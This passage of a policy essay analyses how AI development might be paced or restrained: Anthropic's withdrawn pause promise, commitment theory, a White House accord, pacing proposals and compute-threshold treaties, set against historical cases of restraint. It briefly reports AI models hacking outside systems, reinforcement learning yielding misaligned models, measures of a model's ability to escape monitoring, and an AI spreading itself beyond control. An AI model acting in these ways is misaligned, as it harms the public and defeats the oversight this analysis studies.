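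Anthropic needed some flexibility because its early tests were crude, and a company that could never revise them might have paused over a harmless model or missed a dangerous one. But Anthropic could have kept the power to improve its tests while making its promise to pause much harder to abandon.

The simplest way to make the policy harder to weaken would have been to give the Long-Term Benefit Trust a veto over changes. Since the rewrite, the Trust can demand an outside review and must approve the reviewers, but the board still only has to consult it before changing the policy. A one-year waiting period for any weakening would also have helped. Anthropic can now publish a new version on the day it takes effect, as it did in February. A wait would give employees, customers and governments time to object, and would prevent the company from dropping a safeguard just as a new model made it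 necessary.

Anthropic could also have let an outside body decide when a model had crossed a threshold, or signed a contract to forfeit a large sum if it kept training afterward. Either step would have made the promise more credible in 2023, but investors might have rejected it for that reason. Williams and Freund suggest less demanding measures, such as a minimum budget for the roadmap's goals or a board vote before the company deploys any model above a certain level of ability.

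California has legal penalties, but they are weak. The state's frontier AI law requires a large developer to follow the safety framework it publishes, and a violation can cost it up to $1 million. But the developer may rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate document and calls the Responsible Scaling Policy "voluntary".

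## Limits agreed between companies or between states

Anthropic gave up its promise to pause partly because its rivals had made no binding promise of their own. If every company or state accepted the same limit, nobody would fall behind by keeping it. But each would have to believe that the others would keep it, even when one of them could gain a great deal by cheating.

### Tying hands, sunk costs and foreclosure

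*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would never use AI to threaten their survival. If the United States developed superhuman general AI well before any other country, other governments might fear that it would use this AI to make their nuclear weapons useless and then end their existence as independent states, so they might attack first. The United States could promise not to do this and still build AI as fast as it liked. But the same three main tools are available to anyone who wants others to believe in a limit on AI development.

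*Tying hands* means arranging to suffer later for breaking a promise. A president could make the promise in public, so that breaking it would anger voters and damage the country's reputation. If the president keeps it, these costs never arise. The promise is believable if

cost of breaking it > gain from breaking it.

A *sunk cost* is one that a government pays up front and can't get back, whatever it does later. For example, when a government mobilizes its army in a crisis, the expense shows other countries that it cares about the outcome. Sunk costs can reveal what a government wants, but they don't change what it would gain by breaking its word.

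*Foreclosure* removes the option of breaking the promise. The United States might build weapons that could fire only at an attacker, or AI systems that always refused to help it crush another country. If other governments could confirm these limits, they wouldn't need to trust American intentions.

### Why powerful AI weakens all three

Tying hands fails when a state would gain too much by breaking its promise. A government that would gain $100 billion by breaking a promise but lose $500 billion in trade will probably keep it. If powerful AI raised the gain to $50 trillion, the same penalty would hardly matter. The penalty might also shrink, because other countries can punish a state only while it still needs something from them. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the United States came out ahead.

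Sunk costs are even less effective at reassuring rivals. Let *V* be the value to a peaceful government of avoiding an attack. An aggressive government also gains *V*, plus *D* from the domination it can then achieve. The peaceful government would spend up to *V* to reassure its rivals, but the aggressive one would spend up to *V* + *D*. Because the aggressive government could match anything the peaceful one spent, the rivals would learn nothing from the spending.

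A promise also has to outlast the people who make it. Presidents leave office, and even a president who meant the promise might change their mind after gaining more power than any leader has ever had. Soviet officials doubted Nixon's promise about germ weapons, though he had much less to gain by breaking it than such a president would.

Foreclosure could in principle solve these problems, but nobody knows how to build an AI that reliably refuses such requests. Other governments would also have to confirm that every American AI system they knew about was safe for them, and that there were no others. A harmless-looking AI could still invent something that people later turned into a weapon, or help build a successor without the restriction.

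Patell and Guest also consider using valuable assets as collateral for a promise. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it didn't control and use them remotely. If the United States broke its promise, that country could seize or destroy the chips. This is better than paying money into an account because the chips would remain useful and the arrangement could last indefinitely. But the collateral would have to be enormous to matter, and a country with overwhelming military power might take the chips back.

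The outlook is better if the other governments are unsure whether AI can give anyone such an advantage, whether the United States will get it, and whether the United States would abuse it. Several modest measures might then reduce their fear enough to make attacking look like the worse choice. For example, Congress could demand a say before any first strike, though it would need to word the law carefully. A 2014 bill would have covered combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, but an attack carried out by AI might involve no service members and be over sooner.

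Companies are easier to bind than superpowers because a government can fine a company, block its products or close its data centers. A law can therefore restrain a company even if the company would gain billions by breaking it. Most of the 2026 proposals were for American companies, and they differed mainly in whether anyone would have the power to impose such penalties.

### The staff letter and the White House accord

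On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, so that everyone could slow down together. A slowdown would delay the signatories' own work.

In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He wanted evaluators inside the companies, cooperation between industry and democratic governments on the pace of AI, and coordination with China.

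About two weeks later, on September 29, President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (Trump now prefers that term, and on the same day he ordered federal agencies to use it instead of "artificial intelligence".) The executives came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should have:

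1. Internal controls to monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and to keep it from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team to check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board to receive everyone's reports and make sure the company acts on them.

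The accord has no legal force. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. A company that ignored it would risk only its reputation, the kind of penalty Patell and Guest consider weakest when the stakes are high. None of the four layers limits how capable a model may become or how quickly a company may build the next one.

The accord still has some value. The companies accepted outside evaluation in principle, agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and acknowledged that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. Basu (2026) writes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, seemed more satisfied and said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

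On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, people inside the company had already noticed the danger. The second layer would give it another internal team to issue warnings, and the third and fourth would make those warnings harder to ignore. But if the board ignored them too, no outsider could use the accord to make it act.

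### Amodei's five principles

Amodei's November essay sets out a law that would require companies to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies, or outside organizations licensed by them, would test the models. Evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the same access as an employee. There would be a waiting period before a much stronger model could help build the next one. The final principle is to control the pace of frontier development more broadly.

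Amodei also wants the law to define a procedure by which the government could block a release, or even internal training and use, that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. Lifland supports this power too, but expects bitter disputes over individual models because nobody can yet measure their risks well. Amodei would let states pass stricter laws, and a company that obeyed the federal law could still be sued for harm it caused, as Mowshowitz notes with approval.

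The waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, is the most original part. Amodei wants to prevent full *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI models build their successors, and those build theirs, without human involvement or understanding. Companies already use AI for many smaller research tasks, so a complete ban on AI helping to build AI would be hard to define. A waiting period is easier to define and gives people time to examine each model before it helps build the next.

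Lifland and his colleagues tried to estimate how much time such measures would buy:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| A legal wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Anthropic's voluntary 14 days, if it kept to them throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

By the same model, Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining gains only two or three days, because its other research continues. These are median results from very uncertain forecasts, and Lifland thinks the estimate for Anthropic's delay is slightly too low. The estimate for the legal wait is generous, since it assumes the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

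Häggström compared Amodei's September plan to slowing a car from 90 kilometers an hour to 50 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He wants the driver to stop, and after reading about the 14 days, he decided that the new speed was closer to 85 (Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*).

He is right that two weeks is very little. But Amodei would let a government agency lengthen the legal wait substantially, and that power could matter more than the initial 60 or 90 days. Once companies were used to obeying the rule and inspectors to checking it, an agency that saw something alarming could extend the wait without first persuading Congress to create one.

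### OpenAI's stopping point

OpenAI has proposed limiting the models themselves. On November 30, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable, but companies would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before exceeding each limit. They warned that even a perfectly aligned AI might be impossible for people to control if it was vastly beyond their understanding. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that Altman and Brockman would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender that control.

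That is a striking thing for OpenAI to say, but the limit would need a number. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, had proposed a measure eight days earlier. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next fragment of a text. Its *loss* is lower when it gives a higher probability to the fragment that actually comes next, and its *perplexity* is the same measure on another scale:

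perplexity = *e*^loss.

Under a plan from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, companies would agree not to go below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. Loss measures how poorly a model predicts the next fragment of text, and OpenAI tests its models on private computer code that it keeps out of their training. Loss can also be expressed as perplexity. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is on average as uncertain as somebody choosing between two equally likely fragments. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, or a perplexity of about 2.7. OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems once the loss had fallen to about 0.76, a perplexity of about 2.1, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

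Pachocki published OpenAI's figures to get this started, although he admitted that doing so gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). This sunk cost, in Patell and Guest's sense, is some evidence that OpenAI is serious, but OpenAI would lose nothing more by ignoring the plan later.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 by publishing his own company's figures. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea of shared measures but objected to relying on loss because it leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of overall ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score,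 137 against 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

Kaplan's second objection is that a company could make its loss look worse without weakening its model. His third is that a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce misaligned models. A limit could therefore make AI more dangerous while appearing to restrain it. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning exercises and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

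Pachocki had already acknowledged some of the difficulties, including progress outside pretraining and the problem of comparing companies that use different tests. An independent body could solve the comparison problem by testing every company's models on the same secret text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a limit on perplexity would be good but not as good as other ways of slowing down, and would use it as one measure among several. Kaplan would also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to escape monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

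Using several measures seems better than relying on any single number, but it gives companies more to argue about, and somebody outside the companies has to do the measuring. The Rupture Brief points out that neither OpenAI essay names anyone to do this, whereas Kaplan's post at least mentions evaluators inside the companies. The outside evaluators would also have to examine unreleased models. Outsiders know about three of these, from August, September and November, only because Anthropic chose to disclose them in Kaplan's charts. The latest is well ahead of Anthropic's best public model, as the technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

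### Would limits protect the leading companies?

Axios reported in December that Sacks had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that Anthropic was trying to use regulation for its own benefit. Amodei had acknowledged in September that people accuse the company of this.

The suspicion is reasonable. A company with billions of dollars in revenue can afford auditors, risk assessments and resident evaluators, while a small one might spend much of its budget on them. Established companies also tend to help write the rules. The six companies that signed the accord will set safety standards together, and none of them is a startup. Agreements between competitors can also hurt customers, and American antitrust law generally forbids companies from agreeing to produce less, so AI companies might need the government's permission to agree on a limit.

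But the charge fits some of the proposals better than others. Rules for frontier models don't affect a startup until it has a model near the frontier. A ceiling on ability would hurt the leader most, because it would have to stop while its competitors caught up. A waiting period would do the most harm to the company with the best model to deploy. Anthropic had better ways to protect its lead than asking the government to slow it down. The risk of capture is greater with expensive paperwork and licensing, so lawmakers could reduce it by exempting small developers and keeping the companies out of the body that sets the standards.

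### The United States and China

A limit on American companies wouldn't bind Chinese ones, and so far the two governments have done little beyond their 2024 statement on nuclear launch decisions. In September 2026, when Trump hosted a Chinese state visit, the White House took steps to establish a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which could keep an accident from looking like an attack but wouldn't limit either country's AI.

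Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while restricting its access to advanced chips, and he supports three bills on chip controls. He can defend the restrictions as a way to keep a lead that gives American companies time to be careful. Chinese officials could just as easily conclude that the United States wants to win first and cooperate afterward.

Lifland and his colleagues want an early pause partly to show China that the United States is serious. If China still raced ahead, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. By Patell and Guest's reasoning, a pause should be more convincing than spending money. A government that wanted to dominate its rivals would happily spend money to calm them, but it would be reluctant to give up the lead it needed. But if China didn't respond to a pause, the United States couldn't get the lost time back.

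Any promise would also have to cover private companies. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military analysts treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American power. A promise that bound only the Pentagon would be unlikely to reassure those analysts.

### A treaty based on chips

In 2025, Aaron Scher and colleagues proposed an international agreement that would limit AI by controlling the chips used to train it. It relies on a *compute threshold*, a maximum number of calculations that anyone may use to train a model. As Barnett (2026) explains in *The Closing Window*, states would ban training runs above the threshold and move all but small clusters of AI chips into monitored data centers. Mechanisms on the hardware would check that nobody was using the chips for forbidden training. Officials would track new chips from the factory to ensure they went only to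 those data centers. States would also restrict research that would undermine the threshold, and they could check on one another.

The treaty concentrates on training because training a model is easier to detect than running one. A frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but only a few to run. A few factories make nearly all the advanced AI chips, and most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centers. People could keep using existing models, including those that hospitals and businesses already relied on.

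Inspectors would need access to very sensitive places, including military data centers. Barnett answers that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite their deep distrust of each other. That is a fair precedent, but a compute threshold would go out of date much faster than a limit on missiles.

If better algorithms improve the efficiency of training by a factor of *g* each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take

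10^26 ÷ *g*^*t*

operations after *t* years. Ho and colleagues estimated the improvement at about sixfold a year in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). At that rate, two years would bring the requirement down to 10^26 ÷ 36, or about 2.8 × 10^24. The estimates Barnett cites range from threefold to sixtyfold, which makes an enormous difference:

| Yearly improvement | Operations needed after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
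|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Threefold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| Sixfold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| Sixtyfold | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 4.6 × 10^20 |

If algorithms become six times more efficient each year, a training run that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 46 of the same chips in three years. Inspectors would find those 46 chips far harder to locate than a building with 10,000. A treaty could slow this progress by restricting research on better algorithms, but governments would then have to monitor scientists as well as machines. Barnett suggests regular interviews with researchers, of whom relatively few can advance the frontier. Interviews would work less well once AI systems could do the research themselves.

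Compute thresholds may already be too high. Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations each. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) describes a clarification that this total includes reinforcement learning. A treaty with a threshold of 10^26 would have permitted all of those models. California's frontier AI law uses the same figure to define a frontier model.

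The poster called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that depend on monitoring computing power, because clusters too small to monitor might soon produce dangerous models. Another reader replied that Anthropic had said only "most", so its strongest models may have used more computing power. Kaplan still regards computing power as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since companies need it for experiments as well as for the final training run. Lifland and his colleagues therefore favor a cap on the computing power that companies devote to AI research. Such a cap would be harder to get around by training more efficiently, but inspectors would have to distinguish research from a data center's other work. A limit based on perplexity or tested ability also wouldn't go out of date as training becomes more efficient, but inspectors couldn't check it by counting chips.

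### How governments could lose the option

Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares have long argued for stopping. He asks the narrower question of whether governments could still restrain AI if they eventually decided they had to. He lists 15 developments that could make it harder and judges five of them almost impossible to reverse: continued progress in algorithms, a new and more efficient kind of AI, the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model, the release of its weights, and the release of an AI that can sustain itself without people.

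Barnett calls a model "catastrophically dangerous" if it could kill large numbers of people, substantially help to build a model that could, or be modified to do either. Once such a model existed, governments would have to watch everyone who might be running it, even if its developer never released it. Deleting the model wouldn't reassure them, because a company that had deleted every copy couldn't prove it. Normal training creates many copies, and the weights of the largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive.

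Chips can also spread beyond the reach of a treaty. Smugglers move them without leaving records, and governments may not want inspectors near their military data centers. A government that expected a ban might buy extra chips in advance, so years of talks before a treaty is agreed could make it harder to enforce.

Most of the political obstacles are easier to reverse. Leaders who refuse inspections today could change their minds after a frightening accident, and governments could limit the influence of AI companies. But AI will become harder to restrain as more people depend on it at work and at home, and a war between the United States and China could end any chance of an agreement. If Barnett's argument is right, the chips and algorithms might have spread too far by the time a disaster made governments willing to act together.

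He admits nobody knows where the point of no return is. Governments can't say how many untracked chips would be too many, or recognize in advance the model that will be able to automate AI research. He therefore recommends preparing for restraint without yet imposing it. Governments would locate existing chips, require new ones to report their location, fund research on monitoring, and make companies disclose their models' abilities and any incidents. The United States and China could also begin telling each other where their large data centers are.

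Barnett says these steps would cost relatively little today, and most of them probably would. One of them, meant to keep chips easy to track, is for governments to limit direct sales to small buyers and encourage them to rent computing power from large data centers instead. Small companies and universities would then depend even more on the handful of firms that own those data centers, several of which are building frontier models themselves. That would give Sacks a better argument than anything in Amodei's plan does.

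## What the cases share and where they differ

Governments have gone 81 years without using a nuclear weapon in war, while AI companies that held back a model have usually done so for a few weeks. The table compares these and the other cases. The harm it lists for a single breach is what informed people feared at the time, whether or not they were right.

| Case | Held back | Who could have gone ahead | Gain given up | Could others see a breach? | Harm one breach could do | How long it lasted, and what broke it |
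|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Building | Dozens of states | A deterrent | Often, but sometimes late | A destroyed city, or a war | 56 years under the treaty; three states never joined and one left |
| Nuclear weapons | Using | 9 states today | An advantage in some wars | At once | A destroyed city, or a nuclear war | 81 years, unbroken |
| Biological weapons | Building | Many states | A weapon of doubtful value | Rarely, without inspectors | An epidemic | 51 years under the treaty, but the Soviet Union cheated from the start |
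| Chemical weapons | Building and using | Many states | A weapon that does little to modern armies | Large stocks yes, small ones no | Hundreds of deaths or more | 29 years under the treaty; Syria and assassins broke it |
| Recombinant DNA | Building | Many laboratories | A few months of research | Hardly | Unknown at the time | 7 months; scientists agreed on safeguards |
| Dangerous virus research | Building | Specialist laboratories | Grants and some knowledge | Mostly after publication | A pandemic | About 3 years, then 19 months so far; neither pause covered private money |
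| Edited babies | Using | Many laboratories and clinics | Healthy children for a few couples | Only afterward | Harm to a few children | 3 years, until He Jiankui |
| Mirror life | Building | Nobody yet | Mostly curiosity, perhaps some drugs | Hard to tell early | No obvious limit | 2 years so far |
| AI in nuclear launch decisions | Using | 9 states | Very little | Almost never | Nuclear war | Promises since 2022, no known breach |
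| Two military uses of Claude | Using | Several AI companies | Perhaps billions of dollars | Hardly, from outside the Pentagon | Limited, for one weapon | Anthropic still refuses; the Pentagon has other suppliers |
| Withheld AI models | Spreading | A few companies | Mostly weeks of sales | Releases yes, internal use no | Widespread hacking | Mostly weeks; the companies released the model or a successor |
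| Anthropic's promise to pause | Building | Several AI companies | Nothing, because it never came due | Mainly through the company's own tests | Thousands of deaths or more | 29 months; Anthropic withdrew it |
| Agreed limits on AI | Building | A few companies, mainly in two countries | A possible lead over every rival | Large training runs, for now | Possibly no limit | No binding limit yet |

The 13 cases were hand-picked, so they can't give a meaningful success rate, but in none of them did many actors give up a large and certain gain for long. Usually they gave up something worth little, such as a weapon the army didn't want, or gave it up only briefly. Anthropic's refusal may turn out to be expensive, but it was one company's decision. The best counterexample is the decision by most states not to build nuclear weapons, because a bomb is worth a great deal to a frightened government,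 though many of these states had an ally with nuclear weapons.

Other arms agreements fit this pattern. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) lists limits on blinding lasers, exploding bullets, and weapons on the Moon or in Antarctica as successes. Militaries probably gave up little by accepting these limits. The rules states made around 1900 for submarines, air attacks, and poison gas broke down in wartime, when those weapons became useful.

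It also helps if others can detect a breach. Everyone would soon know if a state used a nuclear weapon, but for years the Soviet Union hid a biological weapons program that employed tens of thousands of people. Few treaties outside the nuclear field require serious checks. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts more than a dozen nuclear agreements with such checks, but only two major agreements covering any other weapons since the Second World War, the Chemical Weapons Convention and an abandoned treaty on conventional forces in Europe.

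Governments resist inspections partly because inspectors can also spy. In early 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, but Washington wanted seven (Daley, *Proving the Negative*, 2026). The two governments never agreed on a complete ban, and the treaty they signed later that year still allowed underground tests, the kind that required inspectors to check.

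Daley, the chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, places AI computing between missile silos, which are large and fixed in place, and biology, where the same tank can make beer, vaccines or germs. A large cluster of chips is fairly easy to find, but the same cluster may do commercial, scientific and military work, and an inspector checking for forbidden training could learn about all of it. AI makes this problem worse by helping inspectors infer more secrets from the same records.

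### The technologies nobody built

The table leaves out many possible cases. Matthijs Maas, posting online as MMMaas, said his survey of technologies people had delayed or abandoned included about 160 candidates, many of which needed much more study. He also rated how strong the restraint was and how well each case might carry over to general AI, though he called these ratings subjective.

People easily forget technologies that nobody built. Maas argues in his Verfassungsblog essay that even those who come across one often assume that it could never have worked, and that otherwise the government would have raced to build it. They therefore mistake a decision to hold back for a technical failure. Other projects may have left no public record.

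Still, the candidates vary widely. England went without mechanized sawmills for centuries because people wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. The United States abandoned Project Westford, a belt of half a billion copper needles in orbit meant to protect its radio communications. Maas finds genuine concern about risks, treaties, reputation or public pressure in only a few cases.

A set of 160 solid cases would show that people don't always build whatever might give them an advantage. It still wouldn't show how often restraint works, because nobody has made a matching list of dangerous technologies that people went ahead with.

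Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, takes the opposite view in *The Coming Wave*, arguing that "proliferation is the default" for general-purpose technologies such as electricity and AI. He says that societies that tried to keep them out, like the Ottoman Empire with the printing press, eventually gave in. Harrison replies in *Efficacy of AI Activism* (2023) that "eventually" can be a long time. The Ottomans had no Turkish-language press until 1727, nearly three centuries after Gutenberg, and AI safety researchers would welcome a delay even a tenth as long. Harrison also doubts that electricity is the right comparison, because individual tinkerers developed it, whereas a handful of huge companies are building frontier AI.

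### Three expensive refusals

Maas's list has little information on how much people gave up. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a series of case studies by Jeffrey Heninger, estimates this for geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials.

This form of geoengineering would put reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. Heninger estimates the direct cost at $1 billion to $10 billion a year and the worldwide benefit at roughly $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. Scientists published little about it until 2006, when the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen broke the taboo. The number of papers rose from one or two a year to more than 50 in 2009.

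Outdoor experiments were still very difficult to carry out. A Harvard team planned a test flight in northern Sweden that wouldn't even have released particles. According to Harrison, the university's advisory committee put it on hold about a month after Swedish environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents Indigenous people, demanded its cancellation. AI Impacts points out that the opponents' argument is circular, because they object that nobody has shown geoengineering to be safe, but nobody can show that without experiments.

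American regulators made new nuclear power plants too expensive without banning them. Reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s and took 2.4 times as long to build. AI Impacts imagines less costly rules, under which nuclear power would be $20 per megawatt-hour cheaper than coal. If it replaced coal for a fifth of American electricity, or 800 million megawatt-hours a year, the saving would be

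800 million × $20 = $16 billion a year.

Cleaner air would also prevent about 20,000 deaths a year.

In Germany and Italy, accidents elsewhere turned voters and politicians against nuclear power. After the 2011 meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan, Germany decided to close all its reactors. Closing half of them added $1.6 billion a year to the cost of producing electricity and caused about 1,100 more deaths a year from air pollution. The Japanese government has confirmed one death from radiation at Fukushima. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, after the Chernobyl disaster, and again in 2011, when 94 percent of voters rejected it.

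In a human challenge trial, researchers give volunteers a vaccine and deliberately expose them to the disease, which is faster than waiting for people to catch it. During the Covid-19 pandemic, 38,000 people offered to take part, but researchers held the first challenge trial only after regulators had approved several vaccines. AI Impacts estimates that earlier trials could have shortened the pandemic by two months, which would have been worth between $0.8 trillion and $1.8 trillion to the United States alone. It estimates that this would have saved about 100,000 American lives by one method and 20,000 by another. PharmaVoice reports that only about 30 challenge trials begin each year, or 2 percent of all infectious disease trials.

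These estimates are rough, and the people who calculated them think much of this caution was a mistake. But even if they are ten times too high, people gave up a great deal. AI Impacts attributes much of the caution to social norms, especially when regulators can enforce them. A drug company that infected volunteers without permission would risk its whole business, not just a fine. Regulators also have a strong personal reason to be cautious, because the public blames them for approving something that goes wrong but hardly ever for refusing something that would have gone well.

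Opponents of these technologies still cite old accidents and scandals. Critics of challenge trials, for instance, bring up the Tuskegee study, in which American officials left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. AI Impacts can't tell whether such events changed people's minds or only gave existing opponents a memorable example.

AI Impacts is most uncertain about who would have made the money. The benefits of geoengineering would be spread over the whole planet, so a large country might gain only about $10 billion a year. Nobody can charge for the cleaner air that nuclear power would bring. The makers of Covid-19 vaccines might have earned more by finishing two months earlier, but demand wasn't changing very quickly. AI Impacts therefore can't say whether the temptation was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion.

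American restraint on nuclear power is now weakening, which seems to support this doubt. AI companies, which would benefit directly, want reactors to power their data centers. AI Now Institute's *Reject AI as Justification to Roll Back Nuclear Energy Regulations* describes the government as fast-tracking nuclear development in ways that raise serious safety concerns.

### Whether this carries over to AI

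The incentives in AI are almost the reverse of those in geoengineering. A country that cooled the planet would share the benefits with everybody and probably take all the blame, whereas an AI company keeps the profits and exposes everybody to the danger. The ethics boards that slowed challenge trials had no stake in the profits, while the executives who decide whether to build a more powerful model usually have a very large one.

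AI also earns money long before it becomes general, whereas no one would buy a partly built mirror cell. Limits on use hold back AI less than they held back nuclear power. Those limits meant fewer nuclear plants were built, so engineers had less chance to learn how to build them cheaply, but an AI company can keep improving a model it never sells by using it for its own research.

More kinds of actors can build AI than nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) found no widely publicized report of anyone other than a state having a nuclear weapon, whereas private companies build the leading AI models.

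Encryption is a worrying precedent because people can copy AI models, as they copied encryption software. Until 1996, the US government classified encryption software as a defense article to limit its spread, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the treaty proposal by Aaron Scher and colleagues. But PGP, a free encryption program, had been circulating abroad since 1991.

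A leading company may not be able to keep its secrets for long. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that Soviet spies got the main ideas out of the Manhattan Project despite its heavy security. He concludes that AI developers shouldn't leave safety research until just before they finish a powerful system, because rivals would be close behind.

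The best reason for optimism is that so few factories make advanced AI chips. Barnett notes that new ways of making chips have historically taken decades to mature, so this may not change soon. Only a few companies can train frontier models, far fewer than the laboratories that had to cooperate in the 1974 pause on recombinant DNA, though the biologists had much less money at stake.

Public concern could also help. Harrison estimates that protests raised the chance of Europe's unofficial moratorium on genetically modified crops by 30 to 50 percentage points, and the chance of Germany's nuclear phase-out by 10 to 30. These are guesses based on a few hours of research per case, and Harrison has taken part in AI protests. Still, both industries lost despite being well funded. Harrison also suspects that universities are easier to influence than companies, so the best time to protest against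 AI may have been the 2010s, when universities did more of the research.

States might also agree to limits, but a proposal from the leading country can look like an attempt to stay ahead. In the Baruch Plan of 1946, the United States proposed putting all dangerous nuclear work under an international body. According to research Hatz describes, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after each superpower could destroy the other. If the United States proposes limits on AI while it is ahead, China could suspect the same motive.

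The obstacles to restraint in AI look likely to outlast the advantages. Software will always be easy to copy, while chips will become more widely available and more companies may learn to train powerful models with fewer of them.

### When one breach is enough

Suppose ten groups try to break a ban and the authorities stop nine of them. If each breach would have killed 1,000 people, the ban has saved 9,000 of 10,000 lives, and most people would call it a success. But if a single breach is enough to kill everyone, the ban has saved nobody.

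AI Impacts calls this problem "tolerance for failure". Someone worried about nuclear waste probably thinks two power plants are about twice as bad as one, so every plant that isn't built helps. Italians could reject nuclear power at home while France, next door, got 70 percent of its electricity from it. But an Italian ban on superintelligence would do little to protect Italians if a French company built one. So if one AI system could endanger the world, restraint as strong as that on nuclear power would not be enough.

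Suppose that a ban has a probability *s* of stopping each attempt, and that *n* groups try independently. As with the unilateralist's curse, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − *s*^*n*.

| Share of attempts the ban stops | Share of harm prevented if harm grows with each breach | Chance of at least one breach in 10 attempts | Chance in 100 attempts |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% | 90% | 65% | More than 99.9% |
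| 99% | 99% | 10% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 1% | 10% |

A ban would have to have a 99.99 percent chance of stopping each attempt to keep the risk from 100 attempts down to 1 percent. Probably no ban in history has been that reliable. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* observes that even the most successful prohibitions have failed to stop rogue regimes and terrorists.

Earlier bans could also survive a failure. The chemical weapons treaty stayed in force after the Syrian attacks, and inspectors kept working. An AI agreement might not be able to recover from a failure. Daley warns that discovering a forbidden training run after somebody has finished and copied the model provides "information, not a warning". Barnett describes a RAND report on how governments might stop an AI spreading by itself, which considers shutting down the internet or using electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics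 on the ground, though even these measures might fail.

The argument is much weaker if a single breach probably wouldn't be fatal. Suppose each forbidden system has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. Ten such systems would carry a total risk of about 10 percent, and a ban that stopped nine attempts in ten would cut that to about 1 percent, the same proportional reduction as for an ordinary weapon. People who think an early superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone therefore need a nearly perfect ban, while those who think the risk is small could accept one that fails much more often.

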